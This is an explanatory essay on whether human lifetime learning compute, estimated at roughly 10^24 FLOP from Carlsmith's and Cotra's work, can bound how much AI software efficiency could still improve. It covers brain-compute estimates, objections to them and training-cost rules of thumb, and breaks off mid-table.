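# Human brain learning efficiency as an anchor for the ceiling on AI software progress

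## What the brain is supposed to show about the limits of AI software

The human brain is a standard reference point in forecasts of artificial intelligence. Forecasters first used it to guess when computers would match people. More recently, they have used it to guess how much better AI software could become on existing computers, a use called the brain anchor. The argument is that AI companies use far more computation and experience to train a single system than a person needs to reach expert ability after some thirty years. Since the brain can learn with less, the excess must come from the way AI systems learn, and better software could remove it.

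*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if humans get more out of each unit of computation than current AI systems do, more algorithmic progress must be possible. The post treats the brain as a lower bound on achievable efficiency, since nothing rules out a learner that needs even less computation.

### Basic terms

A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to do that many operations. A thousand such chips running constantly would need a little over a day. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten,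 so going from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP is an increase of 3 OOMs. When gains multiply, their OOMs add, so a 100-fold gain followed by a 1,000-fold gain is 2 + 3 = 5 OOMs.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use arithmetic to turn an input into an output. Their adjustable numbers are called parameters, and one run through the network is called a forward pass. In a simple network, each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass, as Cotra (2020) explains in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is "transformative AI"). A model with one billion parameters therefore uses about 2 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per pass. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one token per pass. Running this small model to produce a 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^12 FLOP.

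Training comes earlier and takes much more computation. The network repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. Training the billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens thus takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as generating 120 million answers of 500 tokens. The difference is also great for large systems. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, each producing about ten words per second.

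Forethought uses "software" to mean basically everything except the hardware: the design of the network, the learning algorithm, the training data, the prompts, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Software progress is any gain from these. For instance, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. Developers can use such a gain to get the same ability from less compute or more ability from the same compute. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly reduced the compute needed, while the move to GPT-4 mostly added new ability.

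Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it measures hardware and software progress on one scale. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective reports figures from the research group Epoch AI that show physical training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing 3.0-fold. Together, these increase effective compute nearly 11-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude.

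Software cannot supply all of that growth forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that no program will make a basic calculator perform as well as a top expert. The effective limit, or ceiling, is the point past which software on fixed hardware can hardly improve, and headroom is the distance to it in OOMs. If training a system in some skill takes 10^20 FLOP today, and no possible software could do it with fewer than 10^17, the headroom for that skill is 3 OOMs.

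### Two distances

Nobody knows how to calculate the ceiling on AI software progress directly, so the brain anchor divides the remaining room for improvement into two parts, from current AI software to the brain's learning efficiency and from there to the ceiling.

Let A be the training compute that an AI system needs, with the software of its day, to reach the ability of a human expert. Let B be the compute that a brain uses to reach the same ability, counted from birth, and let L be the compute that the best possible software would need. Then

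A / L = (A / B) × (B / L).

Taking logarithms to base ten turns the factors into OOMs and the product into a sum:

H = G + K, where G = log(A / B) and K = log(B / L).

The headroom H is the sum of G, the distance from AI software to the brain, and K, the distance from the brain to the effective limit. If the best possible software is at least as good as the brain, K is at least zero, so H is at least G. If AI systems already learn with less computation than a brain, G is negative, and H can be large only if K is large. Software progress reduces G and H by the same amount and does not change K.

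An error in the estimate of B can make H wrong, even though B cancels in the algebra. The error would cancel too if forecasters measured both distances from the same estimate of B. But they mostly estimate K by listing ways a learner could improve on the brain and attaching a multiplier to each, and most of those multipliers don't depend on the brain's FLOP count. An estimate of B that is ten times too low then makes both G and H one OOM too large. G also rests on better evidence than K, because it compares two quantities that people can at least try to measure, whereas Forethought says its own figures for K involve a fair amount of guesswork.

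The formula describes downward gains, where ability stays fixed and the compute needed falls. Forethought instead interprets K as upward gains, where compute stays fixed and ability rises. The number of OOMs is then the extra physical compute that the old software would have needed to do as well. The downward distance could be much smaller, because downward gains run into hard barriers. For example, nobody could train a human-level system with the compute used in a single forward pass of GPT-4.

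### From the brain's speed to software headroom

AI forecasters first used the brain as a benchmark for hardware. In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. The computers then available to AI researchers performed 10^6. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the idea that computers were too slow went against the orthodoxy of the time. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In present terms, McCarthy was claiming that there was enormous room for software progress on existing hardware.

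Moravec later replaced the count of switches with a comparison of functions. The retina detects edges and motion about a million times over, ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec (1998) estimates 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. An earlier version of the calculation scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and gave 10^13. Moravec then used the falling price of computing to estimate that a personal computer costing $1,000 would match the brain by about 2030. Moravec's own estimate for the brain thus moved by two OOMs in about 25 years.

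The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made similar forecasts, and around 2000 both expected human-level AI in the 2020s. Legg's December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* begins its review of the question with the speed of the fastest computers over the previous fifty years. Legg put the most likely year at 2025 and the expected value at 2028, in a passage that Fernhout (2009) shared on a mailing list that month.

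A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and its operations per second don't show how much compute it takes to train that program. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated this training compute. Cotra assumed a model that uses about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times the central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The compute needed to train it depends on how many examples it needs, which grows with the number of parameters, and on how much experience each example involves, which could be anything from a second to several years. The median requirement was between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

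That was the report's main approach, and it produced three of the six "anchors", for short, medium and long examples. A fourth took its parameter count from the size of the human genome, and a fifth used the computation in animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. The Lifetime Anchor used the computation one human brain does as it grows up, which forecasters often put at 10^24 FLOP. Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

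Cotra's report put its central date for human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to software efficiency, which the report expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. The report's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model gives 2030 when run with corrected inputs. Software efficiency had been studied less than the other inputs but turned out to matter most, and its rapid improvement made its limit a practical question.

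Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI, said in Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that algorithms had room to catch up with brains, which were more efficient than the models of the time. He said brains are also held back because no animal lives long enough to give a human-sized brain all the training it could use. He did not quantify the gap between models and brains or the gap between brains and the best possible software. He was cautious about the second gap and did not assume that it is very large, apart from handicaps such as humans' short lives and inability to copy themselves.

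*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimated the size of each of the two steps and added them up. Forethought's longer report of August 2025 did the same and got a total of 6 to 16 OOMs, with a footnote to the first step thanking Shulman for the argument. By then, the lifetime figure was being used differently. In Cotra's report, it was one guess at what human-level AI would require. If AI companies need well over 10^24 FLOP to get a human-level expert, that guess was too low, and the first distance, G, is how much too low it was.

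### Why the size of the headroom matters

Software headroom limits how far AI could improve if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Davidson and colleagues treat software, chip technology and chip production as three sources of progress, each with its own limit. Software improvements take effect fastest. Shulman observed in Patel's interview that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can be used immediately on every chip already in use.

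The concern is what happens once AI systems do the research on AI software themselves. Forethought uses a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, every doubling is a quarter shorter than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

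A ceiling on software efficiency rules out the absurd result that the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. The ceiling's height hardly affects the timing in this case. With 3 orders of magnitude of headroom, or about ten doublings, software reaches the ceiling after seven and a half months, and with 10 orders of magnitude it does so after eight. But the final software is ten million times more efficient with the higher ceiling. In the fizzling case, ten doublings take almost nineteen years, so the ceiling's height makes little difference for a long time. The brain anchor therefore matters most to people who already think that automated research would accelerate.

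The ceiling on software progress also matters for regulation. Many proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, either by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If software on fixed hardware could improve by only one order of magnitude, these compute thresholds would stay roughly meaningful. If it could improve by several, a developer could far surpass today's systems while staying under the thresholds.

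### What the argument has to assume

The arithmetic of the two distances is trivial, and any dispute is about what goes into it. The argument needs at least these premises:

1. The brain's learning has a cost in FLOP that people can estimate reasonably well. Neurons do not perform FLOP, so every figure is a translation from biology, and Moravec's revisions show how much the method of translation can matter.

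2. The comparison sets like against like. Data, training compute and running cost are separate quantities, and a learner can be frugal with one and wasteful with another. Forethought compares training compute and assumes that, once trained, the AI system does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. If it does less, the software is further behind the brain than G indicates.

3. A single lifetime is the right period to count. Evolution shaped the brain before birth, and to the extent that a newborn already has useful knowledge and drives, thirty years of computation leave out part of what it took to make an expert.

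4. Whatever makes people efficient learners can also work on chips. Evolution developed the brain's algorithm and its hardware together, whereas AI researchers have to work with processors that have constraints of their own, for example in how fast they can reach memory. The brain proves that efficient learning is possible in neurons.

5. The brain is well short of the best possible learner, and the ways of improving on it are distinct enough to multiply together. Forethought lowered the top of its own range partly because some of them might overlap.

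6. Researchers, human or artificial, can find the improvements. Davidson and colleagues estimate physical limits and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before anyone reaches them.

7. More effective compute continues to bring more ability. Forethought assumes that each doubling will help as much as doublings have in recent years. If it helps less, the same number of OOMs leads to a less capable system.

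## How much computation a brain uses in a lifetime of learning

The brain anchor requires an estimate of B, the compute a brain uses between birth and adult expertise. B is the brain's rate of computation multiplied by the time it spends learning. The choice of time matters little, since using 20 years instead of 30 changes B by less than a factor of two. The rate is harder to estimate because it requires deciding which of the brain's processes to count.

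Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists, for the Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Forecasters often use its figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's rate of computation.

### What 10^15 FLOP/s means

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a human brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. These estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. In practice, memory and data transfer often limit brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

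This claim is about how much computation would suffice, and it is weaker than the common shorthand that the brain "does" 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only nearby bridge is steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough. The builder still wouldn't know the minimum number needed to cross the river, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the steel bridge to be "equivalent" to some number of bricks.

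In the brain anchor, B is the amount of computation a digital computer needs to imitate the brain well enough. If a program working on quite different principles could do the same tasks with 10^13 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's claim would still be true, and the reduction of 2 OOMs would count towards K, the distance from the brain to the best possible software.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. On this approach, a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, by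 an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse.

The calculation is:

- 10^11 neurons × 10^3 to 10^4 synapses per neuron = 10^14 to 10^15 synapses
- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reaching synapses each second
- 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The middle of the final range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^15.

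Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many older estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and the recording methods tend to over-represent the most active cells. Carlsmith relies mainly on evidence about the brain's energy use. By one 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the average were 10, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

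The figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from treating each spike as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't need to be precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike accounts for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds. One engineer's estimate puts this at 40 FLOP per spike, which Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to allow for other complications.

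The receiving neuron must also combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. This step takes about as much computation as the synapses do, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. A synapse in this calculation needs computation only when a spike arrives, whereas a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second. A simplified neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but Carlsmith considers that more detail than the tasks require. The very simple units of artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, would need only 10^13 FLOP/s.

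An estimate for lifetime learning must also count the computation involved in changing synapses and neurons through experience. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. If its rule takes about as much computation as the one in ordinary neural networks, learning roughly doubles the total. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity on both sides take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. New synapses grow too rarely to matter much. Carlsmith also expects the brain's other forms of signalling, such as hormone-like chemicals that diffuse among cells, to add little computation, because they are mostly slower, less precisely aimed or less common than spikes.

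The estimate's main weakness is that the choice of model is partly a guess, because nobody can yet measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that silent synapses require no computation. Updating all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond would mean 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before multiplying by the FLOP in each update. Many published estimates are close to Carlsmith's, but most of them multiply the same quantities, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

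### Brain regions, energy and communication

Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), summarises three other methods. The "functional method" takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation needed to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is the best-known example. Carlsmith keeps Moravec's figure of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina but considers scaling it by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The multipliers run from 10^3 to 10^6, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can do things like anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

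Another estimate compares the visual cortex with neural networks, which can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people can. One efficient network uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He assumes that the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons and spends 1% of its capacity on this kind of task, so the task uses 0.01–0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls the two adjustments "very made-up", and they are the estimate's weak point because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning.

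The "limit method" starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erases one bit, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform at most that many FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases 8 bits, and to about 10^19 with the circuit designs that chips now use for multiplication. The method's flaw is that the brain need not work by erasing bits the way a chip does. In theory, a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any. Several of the experts were still confident that the brain erases far more bits per second than the number of FLOP/s needed to match it, and Carlsmith mostly defers to them.

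The "communication method" estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves around it and how much arithmetic usually goes with that much traffic. The research group AI Impacts estimated that 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 signals per second cross the brain's connections. It also found that eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each signal per second on a standard test of communication. Multiplying gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single graphics chip from 2017, and his result suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation. The method assumes that brains balance communication and arithmetic as computers do, which nobody has shown. AI Impacts' traffic figure is also a count of spikes at synapses, which is the main input to the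 mechanistic method.

### Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s

Thirty years is 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, which forecasters round to 10^9. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the lifetime total is 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying Carlsmith's other estimates by 10^9 seconds gives the following totals.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Retina, from edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 |
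| Retina, from neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Energy limit, 8-bit FLOP | at most 10^21 | at most 10^30 |
| Communication, from supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |

The estimated room for software progress depends heavily on where the brain falls in the range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. If an AI system needed 10^27 FLOP to reach expert ability, its software would be 5 OOMs behind the brain at the low end, 3 in the middle and 1 at the high end. Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below the mechanistic range stronger than the reasons to go above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary.

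Multiplying the brain's rate of computation by a lifetime counts everything the brain does as learning. This overstates the computation used for learning, because much of the brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body running. But the brain has no separate training phase that could be measured instead. Developers likewise count all the computation in a training run, including what is used on text that teaches the model little.

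People sleep for about a third of their lives, and leaving out those hours lowers the total by 0.2 OOMs. But the brain remains active during sleep, and if that activity helps people retain what they learned during the day, it is part of the computation used for learning.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, argues that thirty years is far too long a learning period to count, because the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and did not spend every minute of those 15 years learning efficiently. Counting only 16 waking hours a day up to the age of 15 gives about 3 × 10^8 seconds, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Excluding sleep and stopping at 15 instead of 30 lowers the total by only half an OOM, while the rate is uncertain by 4 OOMs. Starting the count at the beginning of professional training would lower the total further, but it would leave out learning to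 see, speak and read. An AI system's training compute includes its general education, so the brain's should too. All of these totals start at birth, so they exclude evolution's computation.

### Whether each neuron is a network

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, could raise the estimated rate more than any other factor. They combine signals in complicated ways and can produce spikes of their own, though simple models treat them as wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. If a neuron does a great deal of computation before it fires, counting the spikes at its synapses misses most of that computation.

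Carlsmith discusses a 2020 preprint in which Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how much computation a single neuron does. They gave random inputs to a detailed biophysical model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each to predict these accurately. When they removed the currents that pass through one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those currents.

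The seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed its own such network, the brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^30 FLOP over thirty years. That is millions of times the training compute of GPT-3. An AI system that reached expert ability with 10^27 FLOP would then be more than 3 OOMs more efficient than the brain, and the brain's example would no longer support the case for headroom.

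There are good reasons to doubt the figure. The researchers found a network that worked, but they said a smaller one probably exists. They also required very precise predictions, and it isn't known how much of that precision the brain uses. Finally, the network imitated another computer model, whose own accuracy is uncertain. In a 2003 study of a different detailed neuron model, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the responses, compared with 82% for a single layer.

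Carlsmith's most important objection is that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could perform for us. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but we couldn't use the hurricane to replace the supercomputer. B should therefore include only the part of a neuron's behaviour that helps a person to think and learn. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing whether a neuron's complexity is useful by trying to teach a single cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

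Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of Anthropic, offered a more general argument that dendrites can't add much computation. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP to add them and perhaps 10 for a final nonlinear step, or 1,010 in total. If it also has ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, and even the maximum number would raise the total only about 11-fold.

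This argument works if every input requires computation at every moment, but Carlsmith counts no FLOP for silent synapses. With 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond and requires 1 FLOP. If the simulation also has to update 100 dendritic branches in that millisecond, the total rises to about 1,000 FLOP. The tree argument therefore can't rule out an increase of 2 or 3 OOMs, though it may be possible to update the branches less often. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much compute firing decisions require, but keeps 10^17 FLOP/s as the high estimate.

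### How much biological detail matters

Researchers who want to emulate a brain face even greater uncertainty about how much computation they need. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note that a 2008 roadmap for the field put the requirement for a human brain between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. They still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Their definition of emulation is stricter than the brain anchor needs, because the computer must reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. A high compute requirement for emulation is therefore only weak evidence of a high B.

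Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for two fairly simple brain emulations. The first uses basic spiking neurons. The second divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each, which probably captures some of the computation in dendrites. They conclude that emulating a human brain would need a very large cluster, but one within reach of leading AI companies. Much of the computation comes from updating every neuron and synapse every tenth of a millisecond. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce it by several OOMs, which supports Carlsmith's decision to count spikes. However, both emulations leave out long-term changes to synapses, so neither could form new memories. Scaling their computation up to thirty years would therefore omit the computation a brain uses to learn.

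Some evidence suggests that much of the biological detail is dispensable. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different biological settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. In locusts, the chemistry of a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer can do directly. Artificial networks also perform complex tasks with extremely simple units, and often work about as well when engineers swap one nonlinear function for another.

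These successes may be a biased sample, since simple circuits are the easiest to explain. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that its biological details help it move smoothly between modes, a behavior most models fail to reproduce. Neuroscientists may also lack the methods to tell which details matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change everything. The techniques found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processed information.

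Because there is so little decisive evidence, estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on where a researcher puts the burden of proof. Some experts start from a simple model and add detail only if there is a reason to, while others start from the full biology and want a reason to leave anything out. Carlsmith's range fits the first approach better. That approach seems more reasonable here because the brain anchor concerns what brains can do, not how they do it, but it could be wrong.

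Recent estimates have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, which it describes as a deliberately rough yardstick, and gives a range from 10^15 to 10^17. At 10^16 FLOP/s over thirty years, B would be 10^25 FLOP.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.24 × 10^18 by a second route that starts from the brain's storage capacity. The lowest figure assumes that each of 86 billion neurons does 1,000 operations, 1,000 times a second, which is the fastest a neuron can fire. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. A lifetime total should use the average rate, because the higher figures would require every neuron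 to fire constantly at full speed, which the brain's energy supply would not allow.

### Cotra's multiplier and Byrnes's objection

Cotra's Lifetime Anchor started from the same 10^24 FLOP. Cotra turned Carlsmith's uncertainty into a probability distribution centred on that figure and multiplied it by a second distribution, centred on 1,000, for how many times less efficient computers would be than brains. This moved the centre to about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra also adjusted the result to rule out very low amounts of compute.

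Cotra's report, as quoted by Byrnes, gives two main reasons for the multiplier. First, many AI models already needed orders of magnitude (OOMs) more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Second, human technology tends to compare badly with nature. In a brief survey by Christiano, human-made devices typically used 1 to 3 OOMs more energy to run than their natural counterparts and took 3 to 5 OOMs more to manufacture. Cotra thought training a mind was more like manufacturing one than running one.

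Even with the multiplier, Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the total weight, because it implied a large chance that a company could already have built transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could afford that, but none had done it.

Byrnes's reply supposes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. If so, the failure of rich companies to build transformative AI proves little, since nobody can run an undiscovered algorithm. The amount of data today's models need is also irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as much data as a brain does.

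Byrnes also argues that the comparison with nature counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into computer operations, and that translation includes whatever efficiency computers lose by imitating biology. Similarly, by Byrnes's rough figures, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. It would make no sense to multiply that figure by another 1,000 just because human devices are generally less efficient than natural ones.

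Byrnes expects a multiplier well below 1 once engineers have had a few years to improve the first versions. Carlsmith's number is for the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood what the neurons were doing could often get the same result without imitating them. Byrnes gives the example of a ring of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round, which a program can replace with a single sine function. Simulating the 30 neurons with Izhikevich's model would take about 400,000 FLOP/s. Computing a sine 1,000 times a second, at perhaps 20 FLOP each time, would take 20,000 FLOP/s.

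The double-counting objection seems right for the comparison with nature. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a similar adjustment for runtime compute. It starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, and adds 1 to 2 OOMs because the brain is "highly efficient", arriving at 10^24 FLOP per year. The usual estimate for a whole lifetime of learning happens to be 10^24 FLOP too, but *GATE*'s figure is for a single year, which makes its rate thirty times as high.

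The objection does not address Cotra's point about data. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, and AI companies have to work with the software they have. If their systems need far more examples than a person does, they will use more compute than a brain even if they use the same amount per second of experience. Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming that someone has found the brain's algorithm. He was therefore estimating the compute needed to train transformative AI with a method yet to be discovered, while Cotra was estimating it for methods like those of 2020.

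In the brain anchor, the multiplier should be left out of B, because including it would cancel the gap that the anchor is meant to measure. A factor of 1,000 between AI training and a human lifetime is a guess at A / B, so it corresponds to a G of 3 OOMs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accordingly uses only Cotra's 10^24 FLOP and compares AI training runs with it directly.

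## Data, training compute and running cost as three separate comparisons

The claim that brains are more efficient than AI can mean that people need less data to learn something, that their brains do less computation while learning it, or that their brains do less computation when they later use what they learned. The lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP is directly relevant only to the computation done while learning.

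### Three ratios

Take an AI system and a person who are equally good at some job. Three ratios compare them:

- Sample efficiency: D_AI / D_H, the data each needed to learn the job.
- Training compute efficiency: A / B, the FLOP each used while learning it.
- Running efficiency: F_AI / F_H, the FLOP each now uses to do a given piece of the work.

A ratio above 1 means the AI system is less efficient. The distance G between AI software and the brain is the logarithm of the second ratio, A / B.

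Training compute is the amount of data multiplied by the compute used on each piece of data. Writing c for the compute per piece,

A / B = (D_AI / D_H) × (c_AI / c_H).

If an AI system needs 10,000 times as much data as a person but uses a thousandth as much compute on each piece, it needs only ten times as much training compute.

### What a token costs

A forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training takes about six. The other four are for the backward pass: two to trace the error back through the network and two to work out how to change each parameter. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual rules are therefore:

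- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for any one token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) follows this convention in its cost estimates and leaves out the idle experts.

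*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for one such model, V4-Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The first rule gives 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP, not counting the later stages of training. The second gives about 10^11 FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running, so total running compute exceeds training compute once users have put about 100 trillion tokens through the model.

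Both rules leave out most of the compute used by attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds little compute for short texts but can account for most of it for very long ones. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. The 2N rule alone would give V4-Pro the higher compute per token.

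### Trading one kind of efficiency for another

Larger networks tend to learn more from each token. Suppose that a company could reach the same test score with either of two models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^10 | 10^11 |
| Training tokens | 10^12 | 3 × 10^11 |
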